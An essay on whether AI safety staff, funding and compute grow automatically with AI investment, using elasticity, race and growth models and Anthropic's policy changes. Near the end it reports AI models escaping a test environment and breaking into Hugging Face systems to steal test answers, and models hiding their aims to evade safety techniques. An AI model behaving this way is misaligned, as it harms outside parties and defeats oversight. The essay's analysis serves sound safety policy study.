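# Do AI safety resources grow automatically with AI capability and investment?

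## What "automatic growth" of safety resources means

AI safety resources are the people, money and computing power that go into preventing serious harm from AI systems. They include company staff who test models for dangerous abilities, grants to university groups that study how to keep AI under human control, and the chips both use for experiments. Some of the growth in these resources is deliberate, as when a foundation pays for a new institute or a campaigner persuades a company to enlarge its safety team. Some of it may be automatic, meaning that the industry's expansion causes it without anyone setting out to increase safety resources. Economists would call this endogenous growth. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to banks will pay people to stop it leaking account details, whether or not anybody there cares about AI safety as a cause.

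How much safety resources grow automatically matters to anyone deciding whether to put a career or money into the problem, because an extra researcher usually adds less to a large field than to a small one. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt derived a rule of thumb for how much less. The rule assumes that a field's problems vary widely in difficulty, with about as many taking 10 to 100 units of work as taking 100 to 1,000, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. Solving all the problems in the harder group then takes about ten times as much work as solving all those in the easier group, for about the same benefit. Each doubling of total resources therefore yields roughly the same gain, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total.

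If a field has $100 million a year, another $1 million enlarges it by 1%. If the industry's growth would have raised the field's funding to $400 million anyway, the same $1 million enlarges it by only 0.25% and achieves about a quarter as much. If that growth doesn't happen, the $1 million still enlarges the field by 1%. Cotton-Barratt's rule is an average over a whole field in its productive middle period, so it's a poor guide to any single project. For example, a project that a company would have done by itself six months later is worth less than the rule implies, because the outside money only makes it happen six months sooner.

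The value of extra safety work also depends on timing. In a technical report, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then a research centre at Oxford, pointed out that if the world needs a solution early, less work will have gone into it by then, so each additional unit of work is worth more. This is a reason to prepare for early scenarios somewhat more than their probability and stakes alone would justify. By the same logic, a donor who expects much more company funding in five years has a reason to give now.

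### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that safety effort grows with the industry may mean only that safety resources grow in absolute terms, with more researchers, dollars and chips than last year. A stronger claim is that the safety share stays constant or rises. The safety share is safety resources as a fraction of all resources of the same kind, such as safety staff out of all staff. A third claim is that safety resources keep up with required effort, which is the amount of safety work needed to keep risk at a given level for systems of a given capability.

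Safety resources can grow in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of the industry and falling short of what is needed. Suppose an industry has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 50 work on safety, and two years later it has 4,000, of whom 100 work on safety. Suppose also that keeping risk acceptably low took 40 safety staff for the old models and takes 150 for the new ones, which can act for days without supervision. The number of safety staff has doubled, but their share of technical staff has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, and a surplus of 10 people has become a shortage of 50.

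A constant share doesn't show whether there is enough safety work, either. If the industry had kept its share at 5%, it would have had 200 safety staff, more than the 150 it needed. But if the new models had required 400, the same share would have provided only half the staff needed.

Published claims that AI safety is neglected often rest on its share of spending or research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs the economic gains from advanced AI against the risk of extinction, puts safety spending at close to zero per cent of world output and calls it tiny even beside the AI industry's own research budget. It also cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Those figures are compatible with very fast growth in absolute terms. The study bases its verdict of "colossal" underinvestment on what an ideal planner would pay to avoid the risk, which is at least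 10% of consumption each year, even with a probability of doom as low as that estimated by the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this willingness to pay doesn't show how much spending is needed, since a society might rationally be willing to pay 10% of its income for something that costs 1%.

### Elasticity and the safety share

A short formula connects the growth of safety resources to the growth of the industry:

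S = a × I^e

Here S stands for safety resources, I for industry investment, and a for a constant that sets the overall level. The exponent e is the elasticity, roughly the percentage change in S that goes with a 1% change in I. Dividing both sides by I gives the safety share, if S and I are in the same units:

S / I = a × I^(e − 1)

When e is below 1, the exponent on the right is negative and the share falls as the industry grows. The share stays constant when e is exactly 1 and rises when e is above 1. For example, if investment quadruples and e = 0.5, safety resources double and their share halves. With e = 1 they quadruple, and with e = 1.2 they grow 5.3 times and their share rises by about a third. Safety resources therefore grow in absolute terms whenever investment grows and e is merely above zero. The e required to keep up with required effort isn't fixed, because it depends on how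 fast the requirement rises. The later comparison of growth with required effort covers the estimates of e.

An elasticity fitted to past data can include deliberate growth as well as automatic growth. If philanthropists happened to triple their grants while the industry boomed, the fitted e would be higher, even though they chose to give that money and the boom didn't cause it. Isolating the automatic part requires estimating how much safety resources would have grown without those deliberate grants, which nobody can observe directly.

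Whether safety resources keep pace also depends on how we measure them. AI companies spend a growing share of their money on chips, so safety can keep a steady share of staff while its share of total spending drops. That drop matters if the safety work needs chips rather than people.

There is a respectable theoretical argument for expecting a value above 1. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews growth models by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020) in which inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology. In these models, societies increasingly put safety ahead of further growth as they get richer. Jones's evidence is that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending. This is at most a parallel to AI safety, because it concerns whole societies over decades, while AI companies are competing for customers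 in the short term.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how the most advanced developers' computing power divides between safety and other uses, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. In the main version, a unit of service to customers is worth the same however rich society becomes. The value of the customers' share of computing power rises as the total grows, while the output of a given safety share does not. The danger also ends with the takeoff period, so less remains to be prevented as time passes. All three assumptions weaken the case for devoting computing power to safety over time. If a richer society instead cares less about additional consumption, growth raises the relative value of safety, as in Jones. If the part of safety research that uses computing power scales with the square root of the total, the effects of growing compute cancel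 out. This range of results suggests that theory alone is unlikely to settle the question.

### The moving target

In a moving-target model of AI risk, the required safety effort rises with AI capability. Safety work that was enough for one generation of AI systems may then be too little for the next, even if nobody reduces it.

Many research problems, by contrast, take a fixed amount of work. Cotton-Barratt opened a series on problems of unknown difficulty by asking how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or to settle the Goldbach conjecture, an old puzzle about prime numbers. No one knows how much work the conjecture will take, but faster computers don't increase that amount, and each year of work brings mathematicians closer to settling it, or at least no further away. If AI safety resembles the Goldbach conjecture, absolute growth in safety resources will eventually be enough.

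*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a developer that splits its computing power between performance and safety. Safety rises with the computing power devoted to it, with elasticity α, and falls as the system's performance rises, with elasticity θ. The paper calls it a "safety tax" when higher performance makes the same level of safety require more computing power, and a higher θ means a larger tax. If both relationships are power laws, a developer that doubles performance must multiply its safety computing power by 2^(θ/α) to stay equally safe. That is a factor of four if θ is 0.5 and α is 0.25. If θ is zero, no increase is needed. θ could even be negative, in which case better models are easier to make safe, perhaps because they understand instructions better.

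Existing safety knowledge can also lose value as AI capabilities grow, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes a variant in which it does. For example, a method for reading a model's written reasoning would be worth little once models stopped reasoning in words. Part of each year's safety budget would then go toward replacing obsolete knowledge.

### How growth could be automatic

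There are six main channels through which a larger AI industry could produce more safety work by itself.

- Customers may pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they value a safer one, and the provider can charge them higher fees for it. Competition among the client firms generally raises the provider's investment in safety.
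- Companies fear liability. More users means more people whom a model could harm and who could sue, and a company worth hundreds of billions has more to lose in court than a start-up.
- Researchers drift towards problems they can see. A doctoral student who can watch a widely used model deceive its user has a thesis topic that hardly existed when such models were hypothetical.
- AI shareholders get rich, and some of them give money to safety work.
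- Laws can tie safety duties to the size of a model or a company, so that spending rises as more developers cross the threshold. In the model of client firms and providers, audits and fines raise safety investment at no cost to the public purse, although they also cut the profits from adopting AI and might slow adoption.
- AI systems can do some of the work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. The same labour could run safety experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power, which would help outsiders to see how much of it does.

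Gifts and laws are "automatic" only in a loose sense. A shareholder's wealth can rise without any concern for safety, but giving some of it away is a deliberate choice. A legislature must also choose to pass a law, though the law then applies to each new company without further effort. Someone deciding whether to add a dollar can usefully ask what would happen if they did nothing. By that test, another donor's gift is part of the baseline, even though it isn't strictly automatic growth. A forecast of the field's funding next year can count deliberate and automatic growth together, but the distinction matters for an argument that nobody needs to push for more resources.

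### How fast the industry is growing

Any claim about elasticity needs a figure for the industry, and the available figures differ widely. Spending on computing power by the developers of the most capable models has grown fastest. Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), put the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and threefold for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and estimates that its computing power grew about 17 times in the two years to the end of 2025.

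These two companies are not the whole industry, and according to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier models. A broader measure is the combined computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that this has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Capital spending by the large cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, has grown more slowly from a far higher base. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at nearly $500 billion for 2025, including some long leases, with growth of about 70% a year. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the 2026 guidance of the same companies without Oracle and gets $720–740 billion. The two totals aren't comparable, so they can't be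 used to calculate growth from 2025 to 2026. But Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the 2026 figure for those four companies is nearly three times that of two years earlier, which also works out at about 70% a year.

The choice of yardstick changes the answer a great deal. Suppose that safety resources grew by 50% a year (an invented figure). The elasticity would come out as follows:

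| Measure of industry growth | Growth per year | Elasticity e |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on computing power | 4 times | 0.29 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 3 times | 0.37 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 0.44 |
| Capital spending of large cloud companies | 1.7 times | 0.76 |

All four values of e are below 1, so the share would fall on any of these measures, but 0.76 describes a modest lag and 0.29 a severe one. The right measure depends on the purpose. For example, Anthropic's own spending is the natural comparison for its safety team but a poor one for university research worldwide.

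It is also uncertain whether the industry will keep up this pace. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, but they leave open whether this is a last growth spurt or a lasting trend. Epoch AI calculated that the five cloud companies' capital spending was growing by 70% a year and their cash from operations by only 23%, which would leave them together with no free cash by about the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald nonetheless thinks four of them will probably have a combined trillion dollars of capital spending in 2027.

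The same formula applies when investment falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving investment would shrink safety resources by about 29%, so the safety share would rise.

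## The case that safety effort rises with the industry

People who expect safety effort to grow with the AI industry give several reasons. Some think researchers and companies will work on safety problems once they can see them. Others point to customers, who don't want to buy unreliable products. Growth economists argue more generally that people spend more on staying alive as they get richer.

### Visible problems attract effort

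In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed several people who were fairly optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe without special effort. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. Developers would notice and correct the small failures, since human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Shah gave the example of fairness, where a large amount of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly.

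Shah estimated a very roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction, even if the AI safety field vanished, leaving only its past work and the conscientious researchers in the rest of AI. The figure covers only extinction caused by AI systems that work against humans to pursue their own goals. It also depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah guessed the chance of doom would be 70% or more.

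Adam Gleave, another Berkeley student, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* that many AI researchers thought it was too early to start working on safety, and that hundreds of times more people would naturally work on it nearer the time. He also thought that people who had never heard of AI safety were already doing most of the relevant research. For example, an engineer who can't get a robot to do what she wants may invent a better way for machines to learn from human demonstrations. If Gleave was right, counts of self-described safety researchers leave out much of the safety effort.

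But Gleave was much less optimistic than Shah. He gave a 60–70% chance that, without dedicated safety efforts, advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm, which is much broader than extinction. He thought the figure might fall to 30–40% if the safety community kept growing at its 2019 pace. He thought AI research rewarded flashy results over reliable engineering, and he didn't expect that to change until researchers faced strong commercial or other outside pressure.

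In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, was optimistic partly because nobody wants to build AI that works against them, so he expected stronger evidence of danger to lead more people to act. Bergal (2019) summarised this in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* as the view that people who aren't worried now may still become worried when human-level AI is closer. Christiano estimated that failure to build AI that tries to do what its makers want reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, a number he called more or less made up. But he still thought the problem so neglected that a thousand people working on it for 20 years might halve the risk.

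Of the four, only the economist Robin Hanson opposed doing much early safety work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people who wait will know more about the problem and have more resources to spend on it. He compared early safety work to setting up a field in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. According to a later summary by Shah, Hanson thought it was worth having perhaps a hundred people pay attention in the meantime. Hanson believed human-level AI was at least a century away and wanted to wait for concrete designs and a clear picture of how AI fits into the economy. Both now exist for language models, on which businesses spend tens of billions of dollars a year. So his reasoning supports much more safety work today than it did in 2019.

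The four were optimistic about the outcome, but none of them predicted that the safety share would hold steady. Shah's 90% also rested on his expectation that more capable systems would be easier to interpret, and on his doubts about the classic arguments for danger. Gleave attributed about 40% of his own optimism to those doubts, about 20% to the AI research community solving the problem naturally, and a little less to researchers paying more attention as the problem came closer. Someone could accept most of these reasons and still expect safety resources to grow slowly.

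Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, thought that much of the disagreement was about how developers respond to failures (*Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, 2020). The optimists expected developers to fix the causes. She had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, expected developers to have incentives to patch the symptoms and release the system again. She suggested studying cases in which technology companies had corrected faults against their short-term financial interests.

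Shah's fairness example supports only part of the optimists' claim. Researchers worked on the problem, but companies kept selling the systems in the meantime. Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. That wouldn't be true of a fault that could kill many people, so the example is weak evidence about whether companies would withdraw a profitable product.

Shah thought that almost any path to extinction would involve an AI system deceiving people, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a lesser deception first. The interviewers suggested that developers might mistake deception for an ordinary error, which he found strange but possible. This seems to me a serious gap in the argument, because a developer who misreads the warning will put effort into fixing the wrong problem.

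Shah later sounded more neutral. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that nobody has a very compelling argument that AI built by machine learning will be dangerous by default, or that it will be safe.

### Safety as a selling point

Companies may also pay for safety because it helps them sell their products. Gleave expected many valuable products to require progress on narrow versions of safety problems, since a machine that misunderstands its instructions isn't much use to a buyer. The model of client firms and AI providers described earlier has the same logic.

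Anthropic is the natural test because it has made safety part of its public identity. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company describes its legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. It also passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the corporate spending firm Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

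We would expect this if safety sold well, but also if businesses liked Anthropic's models for other reasons. The evidence on why customers leave points to price and quality. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and escalating, and that some open models were as good without the price tag. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though revenue still rose 45% in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models was poor relative to rivals, and to customers' objections to how long the company keeps their data.

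Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic used the prospectus to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If this critic's reading is right, it counts against the view that safety pays for itself, since a company seeking investors has good reason to advertise spending it expects to be profitable.

A deeper limit is that customers pay only for safety they can observe. A bank will soon find out if a chatbot leaks account details, but it can't easily tell whether the model would deceive its developer in a situation that hasn't yet arisen. It therefore has no reason to pay more for a model that wouldn't. The failures in Shah's most worrying scenarios are similarly hard to observe. Better outside testing could help by giving buyers results to compare.

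Even a perfectly informed customer would pay too little for protection against disasters that mostly hurt other people. Suppose a safety measure removes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion. The measure is worth $1 billion to the world, but only $1 million to a customer who would bear a thousandth of the loss. If the measure costs $100 million, it would take a hundred such customers to pay for it, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

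A company can choose to spend more on safety than its customers will pay for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This structure allows it to increase safety spending as revenue grows. But its founders chose the structure, and a rival that grows just as fast doesn't have to adopt it.

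### Richer societies buy more safety

The economic argument starts from health care. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones concluded that Americans had spent a rising share of their resources on health over half a century as a rational response to rising incomes. In their model, the income elasticity of health spending is well above one. The Incidental Economist's *Counterpoint*, a blog post on the paper, explains that as people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them than a third car.

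A simple example shows how this works. Let the benefit a person gets from a year of life with consumption c be

u(c) = 2 − 1/c

An extra unit of consumption then adds 1/c² to that benefit. Dividing the benefit by 1/c² gives the value of a year of life in units of consumption, 2c² − c. At c = 1, a year of life is worth 1, or one year's consumption. At c = 2 it is worth 6, or three years' consumption, and at c = 4 it is worth 28, or seven years' consumption. So when consumption quadruples from 1 to 4, the value of a year of life becomes 28 times as large.

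Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell applied the same idea to the survival of civilisation. The original version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, uses this hazard function:

δ = δ₀ × C^ε / H^β

The hazard rate δ is the probability of existential catastrophe per period, and δ₀ is a constant. C is the total output of consumption goods, and H is the output of safety goods. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard rate, while β measures how strongly safety goods lower it.

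Now suppose that a planner assigns a fraction s of all workers to safety and the rest to consumption. Moving a worker to safety costs some consumption, but it lowers the hazard twice over, by raising H and by reducing C. In a simplified version with a single period, the planner does best when

s / (1 − s) = βR / (M − εR)

R is the expected loss from catastrophe, which equals the hazard rate times the value of the future. M is consumption per person times the benefit of one extra unit of consumption, so it measures how much people gain from a given percentage rise in consumption.

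If ε and β both equal 1, the formula reduces to s = R/M. With R = 10 and M = 100, the planner puts 10% of workers into safety. Suppose consumption per person then doubles and the benefit of an extra unit falls to a quarter of what it was, as in the health example. M halves to 50, and if R stays the same, the best safety share rises to 20%. Growth may also raise R, because there is more to lose in a richer future, and this would raise the share further. The argument requires the benefit of an extra unit to fall faster than consumption rises. If it fell more slowly, M would grow, and the best share might not rise.

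A rising safety share doesn't guarantee falling risk. For small changes, the percentage growth of the hazard rate is ε times that of consumption (C) minus β times that of safety output (H). Risk therefore falls only if safety output grows more than ε/β times as fast as consumption. If ε is below β and technology improves both kinds of work equally, a constant safety share is enough to reduce risk. If ε is 0.6 and β is 0.4, safety output must grow by more than 3% a year when consumption grows by 2%. In the terms used earlier, risk stays constant when the elasticity of safety output is ε/β.

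The planner can meet a high requirement for a while by moving more people into safety, but only until everyone works on it. After that, safety output grows only as fast as the workforce and its productivity. Aschenbrenner therefore found that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the scale effect of the risk is large and returns to research diminish rapidly. Long-run survival also requires the hazard rate to keep falling towards zero. If it stayed at 0.1% a year, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

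Under more favourable conditions, risk first rises and then falls as society gets richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economists' idea that pollution rises with early industry and falls once people can afford to clean it up. In that case, faster growth brings the safer period forward and shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

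These results describe what a planner acting for everyone would choose, but competing companies make most decisions about AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly allow for this in the 2024 version, where they say that faster growth can raise risk if policy fails badly enough. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* considers such failures the main problem, arguing that even the largest countries make up a small fraction of the world that benefits from lower risk, and that politicians care more about their terms of office. On this view, higher consumption won't produce much safety spending unless countries also learn to bargain. Health is an easier case because the patient gets most of the benefit of the treatment.

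The model also fits some risks better than others. *Book Review*, an online essay on the paper, uses the example of a nuclear war risk of 0.2% a year, which growth raises to 0.8% for a while and then cuts to 0.05%. If the dangerous period lasted 20 years, it would add about 12 percentage points of risk, and the lower rate would take about 80 years to offset that. Over a longer future, growth would reduce the total risk. But the essay argues that this reasoning is weaker for a transition risk, which society faces once. If the main danger from AI comes when systems first surpass humans, reaching that point sooner leaves less time to prepare.

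The wealth effect is also slow compared with the growth of AI investment, because it depends on people's consumption, which in rich countries grows by perhaps 2% a year. Even with an income elasticity of 2, that would raise safety spending by only about 4% a year, while Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing fourfold. The effect could become much stronger if AI made everyone rich, but the safety work might be needed before then.

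Actual spending on AI safety, at close to zero per cent of world output, is far below estimates of what the planner would choose. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even with no value placed on future generations.

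The shortfall extends beyond AI. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars and pandemics. Rich countries could afford to do so but haven't. Wealth may still push safety spending up over time, but it hasn't brought spending near the level that is optimal in these models.

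Spending can rise quickly once a danger is obvious. In an early draft of the same paper, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Most of that response came after the virus had started killing people. A similar response to AI would come in time only if the first serious harms were small enough to recover from.

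## The case that safety effort falls behind unless someone pushes it

People who doubt that safety effort keeps up by itself can accept that a larger AI industry will do more safety work, but they expect it to do too little and to start some of it too late. A developer would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, and a cautious one may fall behind its rivals. These skeptics also suspect that much of the past growth in safety work came from people who did not assume it would happen by itself.

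### Most of the loss falls on others

A developer has much the same reason as its customers to spend too little on preventing disasters, because part of the cost could fall on outsiders. Economists call such a cost an externality. If a company's model causes a catastrophe, the company can lose at most what it owns, and the damage could be far greater.

Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion and a catastrophe would wipe it out, at a total cost to the world of $40 trillion. If the developer spends $1 billion on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Doubling the spending halves the chance, and spending ten times as much cuts it to a tenth. When the developer spends x billion dollars, its own expected cost in billions is

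x + 4/x

The second term is the probability, 0.01/x, times the loss of 400. The sum is lowest at x = 2. For the world as a whole, the expected cost is

x + 400/x

which is lowest at x = 20. So a developer that serves its shareholders well spends $2 billion and leaves a 0.5% risk, while the best choice for everyone is to spend $20 billion and leave a 0.05% risk. The extra $18 billion would reduce the world's expected loss by $180 billion.

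Growth only partly corrects this. If the developer's value quadruples to $1.6 trillion, it has more to lose, and the best amount for it to spend on safety doubles to $4 billion. If the possible damage stays the same, this narrows the gap between what the developer spends and what would be best for the world, although safety spending has halved relative to the company's value. But if more capable models also quadruple the possible damage, the best amount for the world doubles to $40 billion, and the developer still spends a tenth of that. The exact figures depend on how quickly spending reduces risk, which nobody knows.

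Insurance could in principle keep safety effort from falling behind, because an insurer liable for the whole loss would charge careless developers more. But Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

About 30% of Anthropic's prospectus concerns risks. Chakravorti (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus describes harms such as rogue agents and job losses only as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a second statement on the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to warn investors, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic ignores the risks to other people.

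Anthropic's founders have tried to limit the power of shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. The founders and the trust's members can decide to approve more safety spending than investors would like.

### A race between teams

Competition can reduce safety even among developers who would suffer the full harm of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

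A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, the difference between s and s(1 − e). But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

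s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60% for five teams, while for two teams s is 1 and there is no disaster.

When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to catch up. If they also know each other's, the strongest team always wins, but how careful it is depends on its lead. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

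The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster for µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, at µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

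More information also increases the danger in this model, but a later model, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies that result. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close may cut corners on safety to win.

The 2013 model assumes that there is a single race with one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. But AI companies release one model after another and can learn from failures. A single race with one winner becomes more plausible if AI systems start designing their successors, since a small lead could then grow quickly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to reach that point, and as a warning that the business will lose to rivals if it doesn't.

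The model also assumes that teams can't make binding agreements and that safety never helps a team to win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the second assumption. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. There is some evidence of such copying. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own in 2023.

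If growth draws more companies into the race, each may take fewer precautions even while the industry's total number of safety staff rises.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy tied safety to capability more directly than market pressure does. If a model passed certain capability thresholds, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. It also promised to stop training if it couldn't be sure the model would be safe. Under such a rule, safety work can't fall far behind, because the company has to delay capability work until safety work catches up.

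Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. One executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

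In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of seven outside experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, now allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, which would be the opposite of the Race to the Top.

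Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. But Anthropic's own account confirms the change in its case.

Weaker promises don't necessarily mean fewer safety resources. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that Anthropic wasn't lowering any of its existing protections. The company also promised to match rivals' safeguards where those work better and cost about the same. But it no longer guarantees that it will delay capability work if safety work falls behind.

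### Warnings that come too late

Safety work that responds to visible problems starts only after the problems appear. If required effort keeps rising, a constant delay causes a permanent shortage. Suppose required effort doubles every year and actual effort always matches what was needed a year earlier. Actual effort also doubles every year, so it seems to keep pace, but it is always half of what is needed. If required effort quadruples every year, the same delay leaves actual effort at a quarter of what is needed.

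Anthropic has already run into this problem in assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that by the time one finishes, more powerful models are available.

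Some dangers may also become harder to detect as models improve. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims. Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Shah expected someone to catch a small deception before a large one, but that becomes less likely if models learn to hide deception faster than researchers learn to find it.

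An incident in July 2026 shows that a developer can at first miss a warning from its own models. While OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills, the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

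Nobody was hurt, so this was the kind of recoverable failure optimists hope for. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, developers have less time to respond than many research projects take.

Some of this work may have had to wait for more capable models. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. That supports Hanson's argument for waiting until the problem is clearer, but it also leaves much of the work to a short period just before the danger.

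### Growth that people worked for

Past growth in safety resources may also be a poor guide to future growth, because many of the people behind it thought too little would happen unless they acted. If such people start to assume that growth is automatic, some of that growth will stop.

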